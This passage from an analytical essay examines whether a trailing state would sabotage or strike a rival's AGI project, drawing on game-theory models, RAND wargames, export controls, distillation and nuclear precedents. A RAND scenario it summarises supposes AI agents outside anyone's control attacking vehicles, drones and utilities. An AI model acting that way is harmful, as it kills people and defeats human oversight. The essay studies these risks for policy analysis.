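| Attack pays if L is 100 and q is above | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| Attack pays if L is 20 and q is above | Never | 0.375 |

For the laggard, the open strike has a benefit of 0.5 × 100 × q, or 50q, and a harm of 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 12, so it is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.24. Covert sabotage has a benefit of 20q and a harm of only 1.5, so it is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.075. If the laggard would lose only 20 units from the project's success, the open strike is not worthwhile even when success is certain, because its benefit is then 10 units and its harm is still 12.

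A laggard that could do only one of the two would prefer covert sabotage until q reached 0.35, when the open strike's larger effect would begin to justify its risks. The result is something like an escalation ladder, though nobody designed it, in which a slightly worried government tampers with software and only a badly frightened one launches missiles.

Strictly, r is the extra chance of war that the attack creates. If the two countries are already fighting a major war, r is close to zero, and the open strike is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.04. This fits the record of attacks on nuclear facilities, most of which came during wars. The American decision not to attack China's nuclear facilities in 1964 also fits, since Robert Johnson of the State Department had judged, in effect, that L and s were low and that r was not negligible.

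The example also suggests how dangerous poor intelligence could be. Suppose that an agency's alarms about a rival approaching superintelligence are right only 32 percent of the time. If the laggard were sure that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, it would put q at 0.32 after an alarm and launch the open strike, even though about two alarms in three are false. If it thought superintelligence had only a 70 percent chance of bringing one, q would be about 0.22 and it would hold off. Officials would find it hard to defend such a small difference in the estimate, but in this example it would determine whether the laggard launched a missile strike.

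### Waiting for better information

A real government can also delay the decision. Suppose the laggard estimates q at 0.3, so an open strike now would bring a net gain of 3 units. In a year its spies will know for certain whether the danger is real, and the project cannot finish before then. But by that time the leader will have dispersed its computers, so a strike will remove only 30 percent of the danger instead of half.

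If the danger turns out to be real, a strike next year will bring a net gain of 18 units. The chance that it is real is 30 percent, so waiting is worth 5.4 units on average, more than the 3 units from striking now. The laggard should wait, even though its attack is becoming less effective. If its spies were going to learn nothing, a strike next year would bring a net loss on average, and the laggard would have to strike now or not at all.

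Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its projects and keeps China uncertain about them. Hiding where the computers are lowers s and discourages an attack, but hiding the project's progress could encourage one, because a laggard that expects to learn nothing by waiting has no reason to wait.

The leader could change the laggard's calculation in several ways. If it spread its computers so widely that an open strike removed only 20 percent of the danger, the strike would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 0.6. If it threatened retaliation and doubled the chance of war to 20 percent, the threshold would rise from 0.24 to 0.44, but any strike that still happened would be more likely to end in war. If it persuaded the laggard that losing the race would do 40 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.24 to 0.6. The same reassurance would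 raise the threshold for covert sabotage from 0.075 to about 0.19, whereas a threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

### RAND's sabotage game

The worked example gives only one side a choice, but in Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China can each cooperate or sabotage the other. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate. But if the game is played once, the equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage, meaning that neither can then improve its outcome by changing only its own choice.

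The reason is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The growth figures below are invented for illustration, not taken from Root. The American result comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

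Root's equilibrium is bleaker than the optimistic version of MAIM, in which the two countries raise their AI capabilities slowly and safely together. IAPS distinguishes that version from the mere prediction that sabotage will happen. In Root's one-shot game, both countries choose sabotage as a policy, and growth suffers. The motives for sabotage also differ. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM assumes states put their survival first, whereas a contest over growth could make sabotage attractive to a government that did not fear for its survival.

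The result depends on the lone saboteur doing better than it would by cooperating. That may be true when countries compete for the same customers or the same military advantage. It is less obvious when their economies trade heavily, since wrecking a rival's AI could also hurt the saboteur's own companies. If the lone saboteur in the table got 2 instead of 4, neither country would have a reason to start sabotaging the other.

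### Why repetition may not help

Playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly usually makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose the United States and China play the game in the table every year, and each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30 units to each state. If one state sabotages and its rival then sabotages forever, the first state gets 4 units in the first year and 1 in each later year. After discounting, that adds up to 13 units, much less than it would get by cooperating.

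Root nevertheless reports that repetition makes the AGI contest less stable, as do preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests a likely reason. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not deter either from shooting, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate.

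A wonder weapon could put states in the gunslingers' position. If a lone saboteur had a 25 percent chance of getting far enough ahead to build one, and the weapon would bring it 10 units every year from then on, sabotage would be worth about 33 units on average, against 30 for cooperation. The threat of later punishment would then no longer be enough to deter it. At 20 percent, cooperation would still be slightly better. Repetition sustains cooperation only as long as each side expects the other to survive and be able to retaliate.

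Root's last version adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other states, which could create the conditions for cooperation. If any sabotage in the table leads both countries to cut corners on safety, and this lowers each one's expected payoff by 2 units, the lone saboteur gets 2 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a country that expects sabotage should still sabotage, since its payoff would be −1 if it did and −2 if it cooperated.

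Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Both prefer the stag, but neither wants to wait for it alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another online essay, describes building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them under MAD as a stag hunt, because each side could retaliate and neither could safely strike first.

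Fearon thinks two states in a stag hunt should have little trouble reaching the better outcome, since they can talk to each other. This may be too hopeful for AI. In the revised table, a country that secretly plans sabotage gains if its rival cooperates, so it would promise to cooperate as readily as an honest one would. Talking would help much more if each country could check what the other was doing.

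### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees that shared danger encourages restraint. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I and wins a prize worth V. The AGI is safe with probability π; otherwise it causes a disaster in which both states lose D, whichever deployed it. The loser of the race gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

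Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. There π is the chance that a first strike would destroy the enemy's weapons before it could retaliate, and a state should strike only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the threshold is (1 + 50) / 0.5, or 102, so victory would have to be worth more than the destruction of one's own country. Doubling D to 200 raises the threshold to 202. If D stays at 100 but hidden submarines reduce π to 0.1, the threshold rises to 910. This is the logic of MAD, in which more destructive and more certain retaliation makes states less willing to strike.

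The restraint comes from the fact that a state that does not strike survives. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is then 50 units whether a state deploys or waits. It appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, which leaves a threshold of

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

With the same numbers and no share for the loser, this is 1 / 0.5, or 2. Doubling D leaves it at 2.

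Once the risk of disaster is counted, AGI would be worth deploying for its own sake only if the prize exceeded 102. Between 2 and 102 lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the prize is worth 50, for example, a state that deploys can expect to lose 26 units, but a state that waits can expect to lose 50. A worse disaster only makes the region larger. With D at 200, it extends to 202. In the version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear coming second more than they fear the technology.

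Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI grows with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. At an illustrative learning rate of 0.2 a year, the chance would be 18 percent after one year, 63 percent after five and 86 percent after ten. Delay would therefore be valuable, but a state that expects its rival to deploy next month cannot spend years on safety research without letting the rival deploy first.

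A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Suppose the United States thinks its AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and China's has a 50 percent chance. Going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 10 units, so the United States would deploy even an AGI that was otherwise worth nothing. D no longer cancels in this case, and a larger D makes the race worse.

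Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the developer liable for the damage. With the numbers above, a 25 percent share for the loser raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and a 40 percent share raises it to 10. Closing the suicide region completely would require giving the loser about 49.5 percent, which leaves little to race for. Liability would have to reach 2D, the combined harm to both states. Tan concedes that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that the prospect of liability would still deter careless deployment. This might work for companies, but no court could impose such liability on the United States or China.

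### Does holding back make anyone safer?

The cancellation in Tan's model depends on the assumption that if one state does not deploy, its rival will. Suppose instead that both might wait, and that each gets zero if they do. With the prize at 50 and D at 100, a state that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, since zero is better than −26. The suicide region then has a peaceful equilibrium as well as a disastrous one, which makes it another stag hunt.

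The size of the disaster, D, now matters again. Suppose a state could be sure of deploying first if it chose to. With D at 100, it should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to deploy. With D at 200, that figure rises to 76 percent. States can therefore tolerate more distrust before they race when the shared danger is greater, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

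Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Abraham and colleagues study an earlier stage. In their model, exactly one country will develop AGI, and the first and second movers get different payoffs. An accelerated programme produces a riskier AGI than the baseline one, so a country can make the outcome safer by slowing down. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race.

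Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. They disagree with Tan about whether either government can still influence what the other does, which is more a question of fact than of mathematics. If Washington is certain that Beijing will deploy whatever happens, Tan's argument is hard to refute. But governments are rarely that certain about each other, and Tan assumes this certainty without giving evidence for it.

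In Tan's model, states can deploy or wait, but they cannot sabotage each other. If they could, a danger that does not slow the race would become a reason to attack. The worked example can be extended with a 10 percent chance that the leader loses control of its AGI, in which case the laggard would lose 100 units. An open strike that also halved this risk would be worthwhile once q passed 0.14, down from 0.24. The laggard would have a motive to strike even if it completely trusted the leader's intentions. The argument fails if the laggard would build an equally unsafe system itself, because the strike would then only change which state's system might cause the accident.

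Attacking is also dangerous. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares the contest for control of AGI to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who may crash the car long before it arrives anywhere. In the worked example, this danger is r × W, which accounts for 10 of the 12 units of loss from an open strike.

### The assumptions side by side

| Model | What the states can do | Assumption that matters most | Result |
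|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Bargain or fight | A rising state cannot promise restraint, and war settles the matter for good | The declining state attacks if the shift is large and sudden |
| Powell | Bargain or fight | War destroys a fixed share of the goods | No shift in power justifies a war that would destroy half of them |
| Worked example | The laggard attacks or tolerates | Dominance is about as bad as a major war | Covert sabotage pays long before an open strike does |
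| Root, one-shot game | Cooperate or sabotage | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does | Both sabotage |
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop AGI at a baseline or accelerated pace | A slower programme produces a safer AGI | Restraint is more stable if the costs exceed the first-mover advantage |
| Tan | Deploy or wait | The rival will deploy if one does not | Both deploy, however great the shared danger |

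Only the models that include sabotage or war can directly predict whether a laggard would attack. In these models, the laggard attacks either because it faces a sudden loss of power or because sabotage carries little expense or risk. The sudden loss is uncertain, because a nuclear-armed laggard might keep most of its bargaining power. The second condition is more plausible, at least while the saboteur can hope to stay hidden. The models therefore support a prediction of covert interference more than one of open attack, even when the lead falls well short of a decisive advantage.

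The models also treat each country as a single actor with one set of interests. For the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, losing power might be about the worst thing that could happen to them, while most Chinese citizens would surely prefer that to a nuclear war. If the leaders expected to survive a war in bunkers and counted it as a loss of 50 units instead of 100, the threshold for an open strike in the worked example would fall from 0.24 to 0.14. The threshold would be higher for a leadership that feared its own generals or public after a failed attack.

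Nearly all the models have only two players, but a real leader would have several laggards to deal with. If three laggards each had an independent 20 percent chance of sabotaging the leader's project, the chance that at least one did would be 49 percent. But the chances might not be independent. Russia, for example, could reasonably leave the sabotage to China and let China face the American retaliation.

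## Conduct: exercises with officials and what governments have done

A formal model can show which beliefs would lead a government to attack, but not which beliefs its officials hold. Exercises with officials give some idea of those beliefs, and so does how governments have behaved while the United States has been ahead in AI.

### Simulated meetings of the National Security Council

RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the US president's senior security advisers. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, they argue about what to do, and they recommend a course of action to the president. Halfway through, the situation changes, usually for the worse. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

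Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, is the exercise that bears most directly on a rival's lead. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help.

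The players first had to judge whether either claim was true. Many wanted to race by increasing investment and loosening energy regulations, and some suggested giving American laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of AI than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

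Experienced people given the same intelligence report recommended nearly opposite policies. This supports Mueller's view that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for stability than its actual power.

*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. In one run, all 11 players were current or former officials.

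The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. They said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which they could not do while also retaliating against it. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. In the second half of the exercise they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible, so retaliation against China would have hit a country whose help they needed.

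This should worry a state that hopes to sabotage its rival anonymously. A spoiled training run would cause much less alarm than deaths in Los Angeles, but malicious software can spread further than its makers intend, and a frightened victim may blame the right country without proof. In the worked example of covert sabotage, which assumed a 1 percent risk of starting a major war, sabotage was worthwhile once the chance of a decisive advantage exceeded 7.5 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the threshold would be 27.5 percent.

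### Games in which the laggard attacks

RAND's players advise an American president, and China's moves are scripted. In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments, including the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's designers had learned by 2024 that governments sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI" when they believed they were falling behind. They also found that companies usually ended up racing each other, and often told governments that safety was a priority while neglecting it internally.

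This is fairly direct evidence that people playing the side that is behind may refuse to accept a rival's lead, though "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in thirty. The exercises MIRI has observed usually end in mutual sabotage, which is a milder outcome.

The designers' beliefs can also affect what happens in a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator may well have been right, but the increased risk came from the moderator's judgement rather than a decision by the Chinese team.

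The games also lasted only two hours, whereas Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers had more than a year to decide whether to bomb China's nuclear plants, long enough for the State Department to study how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. Role-play is more useful for learning what a decision depends on than for estimating how often governments would attack. RAND's sessions identified two questions that Washington could study in advance: how long a first-mover advantage would last, and how to trace an AI-enabled attack.

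### The lead that China is living with

American developers are only months ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the best models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. The leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in hacking ability, of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Defense One (2026), in an article on a war game for lawmakers, quotes the Republican congressman Michael McCaul as saying that China is "three to five months behind us", which he considered "not very long".

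The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

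It is hard to see how China could stay so close if it were working alone. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with 7 percent of its rival's research computing and the same number of researchers would progress at about 30 percent of its rival's speed, falling behind by more than eight months every year. The comparison is between two sites rather than two countries, so the true handicap is probably smaller. Even so, Chinese developers must be learning a good deal from the Americans, by reading their research, copying their methods or training on their models' answers.

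The three-month figure may also understate the American lead, because it leaves out models that companies have built but not released. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A Chinese analyst who judged the gap from public test scores would miss any models Anthropic had not released.

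### Export controls

The United States has openly tried to slow China's AI since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the policy to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. It reports that key members of the administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

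Like sabotage, export controls are meant to slow a rival's AI projects, but they are public and destroy nothing. They show that the leader may act first to keep a rival from catching up.

China has not responded to chip export controls with force. In the Paris game, a complete ban on chip exports raised the risk of an invasion of Taiwan, but the real controls, which are less complete, have not led to one in four years. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that the controls have instead encouraged China to focus on cheap, near-frontier models that are free to download, and on using AI widely. Rhodium Group also points out that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which makers of robots and other AI devices need. China could therefore hurt American AI by withholding these exports, an option missing from MAIM's escalation ladder.

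### Copying the leader's models

Chinese companies have also narrowed the gap through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a company might put a million programming questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

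In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) also quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

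If the American official is right, China is a "fast follower" in Mueller's sense and has a strong reason to leave American AI projects alone. Sabotage would narrow the gap, but it would also deprive Chinese developers of the models they learn from and leave them to rely more on their own research, with much less computing power.

That reason would weaken if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Anthropic paused its releases to prevent misuse, but a long pause would also stop Chinese companies from distilling its newest models. Closing off a rival's peaceful ways of keeping up can make an attack look more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argued about laboratory security.

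Some Americans believe that China is already practising sabotage. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, describes a coordinated Chinese campaign of distillation, theft and sabotage, and urges the US government to go on the offensive. The essay comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. Proof that Chinese agents had sabotaged a major training run would be the clearest evidence so far of a trailing state refusing to accept a rival's lead. But the agencies' accusation in September was about copying, and a state can copy a rival's models while tolerating that rival's lead.

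### The Trump–Xi talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS thought this improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. As of early September, the two presidents were due to discuss AI governance again in Washington later that month. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, thought the best likely result was that both sides would call the talks "constructive".

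In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement and considered money and physical limits the only constraints on the race. The US government has created some of the obstacles to an agreement. According to The Wire China, the international network of AI safety institutes includes no Chinese institutions, and the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a list that restricts American exports to it.

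Talks are only weak evidence that either side would accept a large lead. Japan was still negotiating with the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor. A working channel might still help in a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency, where players in every run wanted a back channel to Beijing but had none.

### Developers offer to slow down

American AI companies have offered more restraint than their government has. In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each laboratory show it has adequate safeguards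 before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Although six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, the delay probably gives China very little, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

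MAIM's supporters hope the leader will hold back. Anthropic did so, but not because of a threat from Beijing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay supports Delaney's suggestion that Americans could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns. OpenAI's proposal would reassure China more if the limits applied to secret government projects as well as commercial ones, but it might leave American companies worse off if Chinese laboratories did not join.

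### American planning for a Chinese lead

The CNAS study of August 2026 also considers the opposite case, in which China is about to overtake the United States. CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The choice between tolerating and preventing a rival's AGI is most urgent in the second phase, because by the third it is too late for prevention. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government could then still be debating a preventive attack when its rival already had AGI.

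Stokes writes that a laggard could sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes this passage and another that suggests cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has it. Planners would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and estimate the risk of a general war. Stokes wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify a strike.

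The study recommends rehearsing the decision to intervene, but it does not recommend an attack. It also calls for diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. Still, a prominent Washington think tank is treating an attack as a real option if the United States falls behind. The American plans of 1963 and 1964 for attacking China went much further and were never carried out, so planning makes an attack possible but is weak evidence that a president would order one.

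The study also had critics in Washington. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes on data centres could start a war between two nuclear-armed states. He thought it extremely reckless to attack the centres because of how China might use them in the future.

Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, took the headline of its article *“鲁莽至极”* ("utterly reckless", 2026) from Hartung's warning. It accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It accepted that a think tank does not make American policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. According to Guancha, China's position is that people must keep control of military AI and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon. It added that "technological competition is not a reason to declare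 war".

Applied consistently, this principle would also rule out a Chinese attack on American data centres. But governments do not always apply their principles to themselves, and Guancha does not speak for the Chinese leadership. The article may be better evidence of how differently the two countries talk about AGI, since an American analyst was planning for it while a Chinese outlet was calling it hypothetical.

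### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

If Chinese leaders do not expect AGI soon, or do not think it would be decisive, their restraint is weak evidence of how they would act if they believed both. Western analysts disagree about how seriously Beijing takes AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Communist Party has been working towards AGI for years. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to treat breakthroughs at the frontier of AI as a source of national power. Beijing and several provinces had started local AGI initiatives by 2020, and a national plan of August 2025 included targets linked to AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had reached a similar view in January 2025. It thought the United States had better frontier models but China was better organised to pursue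 AGI (SCSP 2025).

Some of this evidence depends on translation. Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites a 2017 state plan that mentions "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or just AI with many uses. When officials promise to support it with data and computing power, they may only mean better software for factories and hospitals.

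Writers on the other side can make the same mistake. An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, describes a 2019 American executive order as part of a strategy of leadership "in the AGI domain", although the order was about AI in general. If governments read each other's documents this way, each could conclude that the other had a national AGI programme when neither did. This would be especially dangerous if they had a policy of sabotaging such programmes.

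Xi's public priorities sound more practical. After the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, state television ran a headline calling for China to "maintain an application-oriented approach". AEI, a Washington think tank, concludes that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. American Affairs also contrasts high-level Chinese discussion with the American idea of a sprint to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on Chinese industry. One constraint is a shortage of chips, so some of China's interest in applications may come from necessity.

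*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents a "chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who doubt the American approach and think it unwise to rely on large models alone to reach AGI. They disagree about how to reach AGI, not whether to seek it. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that China is putting AI into robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as another path to AGI. Some Chinese companies are more direct about their aims, including DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken openly about pursuing AGI.

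CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and settled on a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it is not the main goal there, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This seems the most reasonable view, because a government can fund AGI without staking its future on it. The Wire China goes further, arguing that the AGI race is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". That was easier to argue before Chinese models came within three months of the American ones, though China may have got that close by following the Americans rather than racing for AGI.

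### Why nobody has seen an attack

Nobody has publicly shown that China or the United States has sabotaged the other's frontier AI projects. This is much better evidence against open attacks than against hidden ones, as some invented figures illustrate. An observer might start with even odds that Beijing is unwilling to tolerate a lead of the present size. If an unwilling Beijing would have been 80 percent likely to bomb a data centre by now, the absence of a bombing lowers the observer's estimate from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If it would instead have been 80 percent likely to use covert sabotage, and only a quarter of such sabotage would have come to light, the absence of known cases lowers the estimate only to about 44 percent.

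Any secret sabotage can have done only limited damage, because American companies released stronger models throughout 2026, though it might have delayed a company by some weeks. China may also be saving its best opportunities. Defense One notes that American officials have long warned that China could hack ports, railways and airports to delay the movement of American troops overseas. Hackers with similar access to an AI laboratory might reasonably wait for a war, or for the final months before superintelligence, because using their access would probably reveal it.

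Disbelief in AGI probably explains part of China's restraint. By October 2026, METR had published its finding that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. An official in Beijing who accepted the argument for MAIM might have seen this as the beginning of an intelligence recursion and a reason to act. As far as outsiders know, China did not respond with sabotage. Its officials may not have interpreted the evidence that way, or they may have done so but thought an attack too dangerous.

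The hope of catching up probably explains more. Chinese developers are a few months behind, can learn from most of what the Americans release, and have a government that is paying for more chips and data centres. Mahmood writes that China aims to overtake the United States by 2030. Xi has more reason to be confident than Stalin had in 1945, because Chinese companies already sell models that compete with American ones.

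China has not yet faced a decisive American advantage, so none of this shows that it would tolerate one. The United States has not faced a Chinese lead either, and the CNAS study suggests that Washington might be less patient than Beijing. If American companies gained the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, and kept their best models to themselves, China would have less hope of catching up and less to copy. By then AI might also have achieved enough to convince the remaining sceptics in Beijing. China's restraint in 2026 is good evidence that it will tolerate a lead of a few months when it can partly copy the leading models, but much weaker evidence that it would tolerate a lead when it cannot copy them.

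## Precedents for making a lead tolerable

If a longer or better-guarded American lead left China with little hope of catching up, Washington would need another way to keep China from attacking. Nuclear rivals have faced a similar problem since 1949, and none has tried to destroy another's arsenal. They built weapons that could survive a first strike, threatened retaliation, and eventually signed treaties limiting some of what they feared. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways of averting an attack on AGI development into three similar approaches: protecting the project, threatening the attacker, and reassuring the rival.

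### Protecting the project

The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any AI-enabled weapons its rivals developed. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win or slow it, so it would still be useful if China were ahead.

Protection can mean intercepting attacks, hiding the real targets, hardening them, or keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Concrete protects a data centre from a missile, but it doesn't stop someone from hacking the software or bribing a researcher. These defences work whether or not the other side keeps its promises, so the two governments don't need to trust each other or admit inspectors.

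But the leader has to pay for protection in advance, and duplicating equipment slows its own progress. An attacker can also look for whatever the leader has left exposed. Burying a data centre in Texas, for example, would not protect the supply of chips from Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Ferguson thinks Taiwan would be China's most obvious first target. Beijing might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist.

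Missile submarines and hardened silos are encouraging precedents, but they protected each superpower's ability to retaliate. Hardening an AGI project instead protects the leader's ability to get further ahead, which is what the laggard fears. The precedent applies better to the laggard's own defences. If Chinese leaders were confident that their missiles and power grid would survive anything an American AGI could do, they would have less reason to fear coming second.

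Mazarr wants both countries to have that confidence. His "Resilient Equilibrium" includes stronger defences, mutual promises of restraint, good intelligence and continued investment in AI. He admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he relies most on resilience.

### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each could still disable the others' AI projects. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves open to each other's missiles.

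The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that defences can make war more likely. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A network of 200 perfect interceptors would stop only a fifth of a full attack, but it could stop all 100 missiles left for retaliation. The network would therefore be most useful to a state that struck first.

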